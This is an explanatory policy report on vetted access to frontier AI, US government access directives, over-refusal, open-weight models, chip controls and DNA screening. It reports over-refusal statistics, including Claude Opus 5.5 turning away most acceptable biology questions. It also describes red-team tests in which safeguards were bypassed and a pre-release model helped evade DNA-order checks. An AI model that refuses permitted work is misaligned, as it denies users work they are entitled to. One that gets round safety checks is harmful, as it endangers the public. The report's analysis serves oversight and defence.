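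Drago and Laine base their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with mixed economies. A ruler who gets money from these resources can neglect the country's people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still needs workers to pump it. They expect companies to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first and then replace workers at each level above. So far, the missing first jobs in ADP's records fit only the first step. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

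Drago and Laine also report the best evidence that this outcome is not inevitable, which comes from the same comparison with oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil mostly escaped the political damage, so countries should strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

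Some readers who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* online reject the argument for other reasons. One doesn't believe the standard account of the resource curse. Another thinks an AI able to run an economy would be too capable for anyone to control, so its owners would be in as much danger as everyone else. This is Alexander's old worry about AI that obeys nobody. If that worry is right, the intelligence curse describes a world where people have already solved the hardest problem, which is controlling the AI.

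Companies need customers, which is often given as a reason they can't let everyone become poor. Drago and Laine answer that companies and governments could trade land, energy, computing and robots among themselves. That is possible, but it assumes that AI replaces nearly all human work. As long as some necessary work still needs people, those who do it can bargain.

AI companies can collect huge profits only if customers have no good alternative. If several companies have similarly capable models and open-weight models are only a few months behind, competition could push the price of AI towards the cost of running it. The profits would then go to whoever owns the chips, power stations and land. Ordinary people would be no better off as workers, but they would pay less for AI. The profits would also be spread somewhat more widely, because more people own power stations than own frontier models.

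### Ways of sharing the gains

Drago and Laine want AI in the hands of ordinary people, partly so that they still have something to sell. In 2024, Sam Altman suggested going further by giving everyone a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. This would help with access, but with today's supply each share would be small. Ten million advanced chips divided among 8 billion people would give each person 108 seconds of one chip a day, worth about $22 a year at a rental price of $2 an hour. The share would become a real income only if computing became a far bigger part of the economy without becoming much cheaper. Until then, it would mainly be useful to people who pooled their shares for a purpose, such as a patients' group looking for a treatment, though they would still need a laboratory.

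A government could run a public AI service like a library, paying for the model and checking its advice on common matters such as benefits, tenancy or crop disease. If the explanation in *Verified, not generated* is right, checked advice should help weaker users more than a free subscription to an unchecked chatbot would, and guidance like Anand and Idan's concept maps could help further. But people would have to trust the government with their questions, and the service would not change who owns the factories or the data centres.

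Broad ownership would share the profits from AI directly. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop general AI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or single them out for punitive taxes. Bostrom argues that investors everywhere would have a reason to defend the arrangement, and that rival countries could buy shares instead of racing to develop the AI themselves.

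Bostrom compares the fairness of his plan with that of an American state project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a Gini of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If an American project benefited all Americans equally and nobody else, 4.2% of the world's people would share everything, and the Gini would be 0.96. His plan would be less unequal by this measure, as he says, but still extremely unequal. People who can't afford shares would get nothing directly, and he relies on taxes, charities and government funds to reach them.

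Owning shares also doesn't necessarily bring control. In one version, Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000, though he stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. If founders held 1% of the shares and the public held the rest, the founders would have 91% of the votes. In the same version, governments help a single company by hindering its rivals. Its shareholders would be in the position of the lone kettle maker, and people without shares would pay the higher price.

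A fund like Norway's would include people who can't afford to invest, because every citizen has a stake in it without buying anything. It would leave out everyone in countries without an AI industry, unless their government bought shares or a country with the industry chose to split the gains. Drago and Laine think governments would hesitate to tax AI heavily to pay people an income, because their country might fall behind those that didn't.

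Money alone wouldn't give people a say in how anyone uses the AI. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, so they don't need wealth or a party behind them. But an assembly has power only if the people who run the data centres obey it, so governments would have to give it legal authority while they still depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

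## Who decides who may use the strongest systems?

Whoever runs a data centre can usually decide who may use the models inside it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can open a model to the public, sell it only to customers it has checked, or keep it to itself. During 2026 the US government became more involved in these decisions, mostly without new laws. But neither a company nor a government can withhold an open-weight model from someone who has already downloaded it.

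### One model, two sets of refusals

Vetted access means releasing a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. OpenAI uses it for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's account of the release's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and had no extra training. The two differ in what they refuse and who can use them.

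On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Because the two models have the same weights, the gap in scores almost certainly comes from the refusals and not from a difference in knowledge. A biologist without approval therefore uses Astra, which refuses some questions it could answer correctly.

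Approved customers also get more refusals than before, since the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8%. The new version is much more capable, scoring 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists, up from 44.0%. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

To get access, an organisation must show that it does legitimate work in the life sciences, has a credible use for the model, and controls which staff can use it. A qualified person must review the model's output before anyone relies on it in an experiment or publication. Government bodies apply by a separate route, limited to purposes such as biodefence. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests for help making biological weapons.

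In April, OpenAI offered the original GPT-Rosalind only to qualified business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Since 11 September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

### Three tiers for security work

Anthropic has a similar scheme for computer security, which it enlarged on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work because it is dual use. Anyone can still ask those models to review code or patch a known problem. Approved users get fewer blocks, and how many fewer depends on their tier. The rules are in a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

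| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
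| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their registration details and confirm that they use certain account protections. For Red Team Access, organisations must run background checks, control the devices their testers use, and give evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or published research. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and physical damage in every tier. It normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse.

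Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage attacks, five times each, at each access tier. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

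That is a success rate of 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives practically the same rate, 67.6%, for the model with no safeguards. So for attacks of this kind, a Red Team customer has the model's full ability, and safety depends on whether Anthropic chose its customers well.

Giving defenders access has large benefits. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier scheme for its strongest models, found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July 2026. When it expanded the scheme, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone.

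### Washington steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government could then examine the model for up to 30 days before its release. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that the order cited no statute allowing a compulsory licence.

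Within two weeks the administration went much further, directing Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models the company had just released. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 was a stronger related model. Anthropic complied by taking both offline, so Americans lost access too.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

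In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That reply seems inconsistent with the approved list for GPT-5.6, though the official might say that OpenAI had agreed to a request.

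The framework was ready in early August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing, and exempts open-weight models from American companies. Executives said skipping the review would be risky even though it is voluntary, because a maker that had refused testing would face hard questions if its model caused harm.

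Commentators on both sides of American politics dispute the word "voluntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the right, both make this argument.

In September the White House reached an accord with six companies on how they control their AI models. On 3 December they agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments could make the models safer, but they don't give anyone a right to use them.

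### Honest people turned away

A filter that blocks attackers also blocks some honest users. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, measures both effects with BioTIER, a set of 542 questions written by specialists. A public model should refuse the hazardous questions and answer the harmless and borderline ones.

In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions, but on 29 October it answered only 37.3% of the acceptable ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the acceptable questions and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered nearly all the acceptable questions, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month.

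Suppose a million people ask one question each and 100 of them mean harm. If those 100 ask questions like the hazardous ones, and everyone else asks questions like the acceptable ones, the results would be roughly these:

| Model and date | Harmful requests answered | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | 1 | 627,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | 1 | 433,000 |
| Grok 4.7, early November | 20 | 20,000 |

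Real users would meet far fewer refusals, because most people's questions about biology are far from anything harmful. Still, in this comparison, Claude's October settings would have stopped 19 more harmful requests than Grok's and refused about 607,000 more honest people. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage one answered harmful request could do. Anthropic's improvement within a week suggests that developers can fix some wrongful refusals without answering more harmful requests.

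Checking people instead of questions should help, because a virologist with an alarming question can prove that she is a virologist. But established organisations can produce such proof most easily. A self-taught security tester can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good she is. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A patients' group that wants to study its own disease might struggle to show that it has the controls OpenAI asks for.

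Nationality is a much cruder test. The June directive would have excluded a hospital's security team in Germany but not a criminal in Texas. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in his field thought the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. If he was right, the ban deprived honest users of a good model while stopping few people who meant harm.

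Critics also found it odd that the stronger Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. That order is easier to justify, because the government restored access to Mythos 5 only for a small group of known defenders, while Fable 5 was for everyone.

### Dangerous people let in

Four of the 50 attempted attacks under Defense Access succeeded, or 8%. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, someone who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The attempts probably aren't independent, because some attacks are easier than others. A customer who was repeatedly blocked might also attract Anthropic's attention, which is one reason the company keeps records.

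Developers usually guard against dangerous biology requests by training the model to refuse and by running separate filters that can block a request or an answer. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers switched off the filters on an early version of OpenAI's newest flagship model and asked it for help getting past the safety checks on DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

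SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters. Versions with both layers switched on had refused every request throughout. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The public was therefore probably never exposed to this weakness. But SecureBio points out that a developer may turn the filters off for trusted users, leaving the model's own refusals as the only safeguard. The weakness could then matter a lot in a vetted scheme. The stakes are high because the early version scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline was 21.6%, though answering questions is not the same as working in a laboratory.

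The outsiders found the problem only because OpenAI gave them access before the release, including to versions with the safeguards removed. Their result covers only one kind of request, so it doesn't rule out that a determined user would find another way around the safeguards.

Vetting can also fail after a user is approved, and better filters won't prevent this. An approved employee may become angry with an employer, or a thief may get into an approved account. Limits of 75 or 25 users leave few chances for this to happen. If someone stole the weights of GPT-6 Astra, the difference between the public model and GPT-Rosalind-6 would disappear, since both are the same file.

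### Who hears an appeal?

An applicant Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

Most businesses choose their customers in this way, and someone rejected by one AI company can try another. The lack of an appeal matters more when only two or three companies have models that can find a certain kind of flaw. A volunteer who maintains widely used software and can't get approval from any of them has to wait while other people, perhaps including attackers, search the code. Foreign organisations have a particular problem with the top tier. An Indian grid operator that wants to test its own network with Anthropic's least restricted model must pass a review in which the US government takes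 part.

People expect more from a government making this decision than from a business. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the GPT-5.6 arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the August framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered. A company that hasn't been allowed to read the rules can't show that officials broke them.

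Courts offer only partial help. Just Security predicts that they would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorizes. But a company that agrees to a nominally voluntary request gives up most of its grounds for a legal challenge, and its customers have none. Anthropic is suing the government over a separate decision, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a national security risk, and that case is moving slowly even though the company has plenty of lawyers.

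There is still a good case for involving the government. The company that sells a model earns the revenue but bears only part of the harm if someone misuses it. Officials may know about planned attacks that the company doesn't, and voters can eventually replace the people who appoint those officials. These points support a published rule that sets deadlines and requires officials to explain their decisions, which the US doesn't yet have.

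Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November, may legislate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking a bill on frontier AI to add more reporting of safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have legal authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. That power would be stronger than any in the June order, but a company would at least know what it was and could challenge its use.

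The European Union already has such a law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it if it poses a serious risk across the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, but a user who loses access has no comparable way to appeal.

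The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on models that the Commission considers a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A recall would work well on a closed model, but for an open-weight one it would remove only the official download, not the copies people already have.

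### When the open model arrives

Once an open-weight model can do what a restricted one does, restricting access no longer protects anyone from a person willing to use the open model. Honest customers who prefer the restricted model, or whose employers require it, still have to complete the forms to get access.

Vetted access therefore gives approved companies only a head start. If open models are six or seven months behind on security tasks, a company that waits two months for approval loses about a third of it. OpenAI accepts that the head start is temporary. A spokesperson said in April that "cyber capabilities are going to diffuse", according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*.

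Under the American framework, officials want to examine closed models, which a company can withdraw within hours, and, oddly, to exempt American open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The exemption does little harm while open models are clearly weaker, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that open models did not yet match the top American systems. But if the exemption stays as it is, the first American open model to match those systems could come out without any government test.

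Price is one reason American companies use Chinese open models. According to a November report by Republicans in the US House of Representatives, summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The share across the whole economy could be lower, because OpenRouter's customers care about price more than most. But the figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

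Control matters to these companies as well. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb told the investigators that closed models gave it only "limited flexibility". A company that holds the weights also doesn't have to worry about a directive taking its model offline, as happened to Fable 5's users in June. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies have a commercial interest in preserving this access because cheap models save them money, while the makers of closed models have a commercial interest in restricting it.

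Some objections to open weights are much stronger than others. The House report warns that Chinese models may contain security problems that ordinary tests would miss. Uren finds this vague, since it could be true of any AI system, and he notes that companies already take precautions. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files. The report's concern about dependence on China is more serious. If American companies build their products on free Chinese models and the releases stop, those companies would keep the old models but fall behind.

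The most serious objection is Amodei's fear that AI could spread the means of making biological weapons, and it applies to an American open model as much as to a Chinese one. Someone who downloads a model can switch off the filters and retrain it not to refuse, which removes both safeguards that SecureBio tested. No company can notice a suspicious user or close their account.

It is unclear how many people would use such a model for biological harm. The biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis points out that people commit cyberattacks all the time, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. If that is only because few people have been able to carry them out, an open model could quickly change that. This is a good reason to test an open model for dangerous biological abilities before release, which the exemption doesn't require.

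One possible bargain would protect developers of open models from some lawsuits if they released the weights on an agreed schedule, after defenders had used the model for several months. This suits software better than biology, where fixing weaknesses can take far longer than any delay a developer would accept. The legal protection might also leave people harmed by a careless release unable to sue. And a Chinese developer that didn't need American legal protection could publish whenever it liked.

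The administration has considered a milder measure, requiring American companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service but says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models. According to HeadTopics' *Trump administration weighs requiring US firms to disclose Chinese AI model use*, it was unclear in late 2026 whether the plan had much support. Companies could still use Chinese models under the plan, so it would deter only those that minded the publicity.

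The Chinese Embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes politicising technology and that such measures would stifle AI progress worldwide. The House report describes China's free releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The releases can serve that purpose and still be useful to the people who download them. Uren would prefer the United States to respond by building up its own open models. This could reduce dependence on China, though Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open model, was much further behind the frontier when it was released than the best Chinese model had been at its own release. More American open models would not reduce the danger of biological weapons, and might increase it.

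### What chip controls can still do

Control over chips gives the US government its strongest influence over models made abroad, because nobody can copy a chip the way anyone can copy a model's weights.

Until November, Chinese developers could get around the limits on buying advanced chips by renting them in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November, Lau and colleagues report. A week later, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which limits what American firms may sell them. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

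By May, the same department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip in the approved sales.

Whether controls work depends on how many chips a developer needs:

Chips = training operations / (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

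Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what a good data-centre chip achieves in practice, and training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. With Epoch AI's estimates for two models, the formula gives:

| Model | Training operations | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About 1,900 |
| Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 160,000 |

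A developer could rent 1,900 chips through a few companies with harmless names, but would find it very hard to hide 160,000. Developers actually need more chips than these figures suggest, because they run many experiments before the final training run. Controls are therefore most likely to work against the largest training runs, and against Chinese companies that want to serve hundreds of millions of customers. They are much less likely to stop someone from training a model the size of Kimi K2.5.

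Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 within months, which shows a serious limit of chip controls. If smaller developers can keep catching up so cheaply, the controls delay open models by months at best. They could matter much more if future progress depends on enormous training runs that nobody can imitate cheaply. They would also work better alongside limits on distillation, since a developer short of chips gains the most from copying a stronger model's answers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying, but the government had not imposed any by late November.

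The rule on renting will be hard to enforce. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, but somebody in Shanghai can use a chip located in Malaysia. To detect this, the cloud company has to find out who its customer really is, and it has a financial incentive not to check too closely. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that some members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence budget law, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

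A broad ban would also exclude many harmless users, such as a Chinese hospital training a model to read X-rays. Companies can apply for a licence, and those on the Entity List can ask the Commerce Department to remove them, so this system has a more formal appeals process than any of the schemes for access to models. The history of the H200 chip suggests that personal access to the president also helps companies get permission.

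Chip controls are weakest once an open model exists, because running one copy takes a few chips, not thousands. A small group that wanted to misuse a downloaded model would need about the same equipment as a small business using it, and American export rules don't apply to sales within the United States.

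## What can be done once a capability cannot be recalled?

Nobody can take an open-weight model back from the people who have downloaded it, but to cause harm with it, they would still have to choose a harmful plan, get whatever else the plan needs, and carry it out against people who may be ready for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask what society can do at these later steps. They call such measures adaptation, meaning that the measures reduce the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it.

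People have adapted to other technologies that nobody could withdraw. Britain has far more cars than in the past, but fewer pedestrians die on its roads, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

### Three chances to intervene

Harm from AI usually develops in five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes some initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Vetted access and chip controls act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues propose a type of measure for each of the other three. Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely by making it harder or by credibly threatening punishment. Defence makes dangerous use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider effects if that harm occurs.

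| | A germ released on purpose | An attack on a hospital's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Someone uses a downloaded model to help make a germ | Criminals use the model to find a way into the network |
| Avoidance | DNA suppliers check orders and customers | Police forces cooperate across borders to catch attackers |
| Initial harm | The first people fall ill | The criminals lock the patient records |
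| Defence | Clean indoor air and masks | Staff fix known flaws and limit who can open the records |
| Wider effects | An epidemic | Cancelled operations and late diagnoses |
| Remedy | Early detection, treatments and vaccines | Offline backups, paper procedures and help from other hospitals |

The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. For example, masks protect the first people exposed to the germ and also slow the epidemic that follows.

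Several mediocre measures can work well together because their effects multiply:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals attack a country's hospitals ten times a year, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs £20 million. The expected cost is £100 million a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the chance of success and remedy halves the damage, the cost falls to £12.5 million. A single measure would have to prevent seven-eighths of the harm to do as well. But the measures can fail together. If a hospital keeps its backups on the same network as its records, one break-in defeats both the defence and the remedy.

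Defence worked in October 2026 against a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the British government and other organisations took some sites offline as a precaution, and that nobody had reported a successful attack. The public temporarily lost some services, but the harm was modest. People can't cut themselves off in the same way while they wait for a vaccine, although the lockdowns of 2020 were an attempt to do so.

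Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat three steps: forecast the risks, compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The last step can be very slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

### The adaptation buffer

Society may not have decades to adapt to AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available.

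Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to people who want to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous models. She accepts that AI could help terrorists and that even one attack could be catastrophic, but she objects to the amount of monitoring that containment would require. Governments can watch the few companies able to build the best model at any given time. However, helping a beginner attack a power grid takes only a fixed level of ability, and reaching that level keeps getting cheaper. A government trying to contain that ability would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

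Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore wants governments to use the delay to prepare. They can lengthen it by slowing open releases somewhat or forecasting capabilities earlier.

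The obvious objection is that the buffer is too short for most of what governments need to do. Open-weight models have recently been six or seven months behind on security tasks, while institutions move at a different speed:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Replacing the American rules on DNA orders, from the president's instruction to full force | 29 months |
| Authorising the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence | 11 months |
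| Opening Britain's new National Biosecurity Centre, from its announcement | About 8 years |

The last figure comes from Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*, a Vietnamese report that gives 2033–34 as the planned opening.

In biology, the buffer may already have run out for some capabilities. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. If open models catch up as quickly in biology as in other areas, they reached that level by about February 2026, some 20 months before the American DNA rules take full effect. This is a rough guess, because the lag in biology may differ. The Boston laboratory trial also suggests that beginners' lack of practical skill provides some extra time.

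The buffer can also end without a new model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes several ways to get more from an existing one. Users can let it use more computing power on each problem or connect it to better tools. In one experiment, a new way of combining a small model's answers made it perform as well as some larger reasoning models. Once someone publishes such a method, anyone with a downloaded model can try it, so a forecast based only on model release dates would miss these improvements.

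Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short and that several crises at once could overwhelm her strategy. The table still supports starting early more than giving up. A hospital can make offline backups before anyone knows which model will threaten it. Governments can also act in stages, since a rule that covers most DNA suppliers next year does some good even if a new laboratory opens in 2033.

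### Checking DNA orders

Checks on physical steps work whichever AI wrote the plan, and they also work on people who don't use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck once the weights are public. In biology, the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium may be synthetic DNA.

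Scientists can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening an order means checking the sequence against stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins, and confirming that the customer is a real person with a legitimate use. Suppliers developed software for this in the mid-2000s, and many of the large ones have screened voluntarily for years.

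The United States issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
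- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy came 15 months late and won't take full effect until October 2027. Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. It also doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy those machines back. NIST also has a lot to do quickly, with no guarantee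 of funding.

Congress could close the main gap by passing a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, with audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Both groups stand to benefit, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to want their rivals to bear the same cost, and AI companies would get a safeguard that someone else has to run.

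Europe has moved towards similar rules. In October 2024, Britain asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, but its guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but it will not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad sooner than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That effect should be weaker while the rules apply only to federally funded buyers.

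Good rules would still leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, about 28% of all companies could still either not screen or fail the test (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). The share of orders at risk would probably be smaller, since large suppliers are more likely to screen. Monrad and colleagues also want legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and with little delay, because a slow system would hold up vaccine researchers.

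### Laboratories, materials and robots

An automated laboratory could check more than a DNA supplier can, because it handles the whole experiment rather than one ingredient. It could verify the customer's identity, have a biologist review unusual requests, and keep records. Rules for these checks are much less developed than those for DNA. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026), the US Treasury proposed a rule in October 2026 that mentions remotely operated "cloud labs", but it concerns American investment in foreign technology. It doesn't cover whose experiments a laboratory may run.

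Controls on materials work best where few people need the material and few companies sell it, and badly for supplies that every university buys in bulk. Someone also has to recognise a suspicious shipment. American border agents can seize biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, and officials have found some unlicensed laboratories only by accident.

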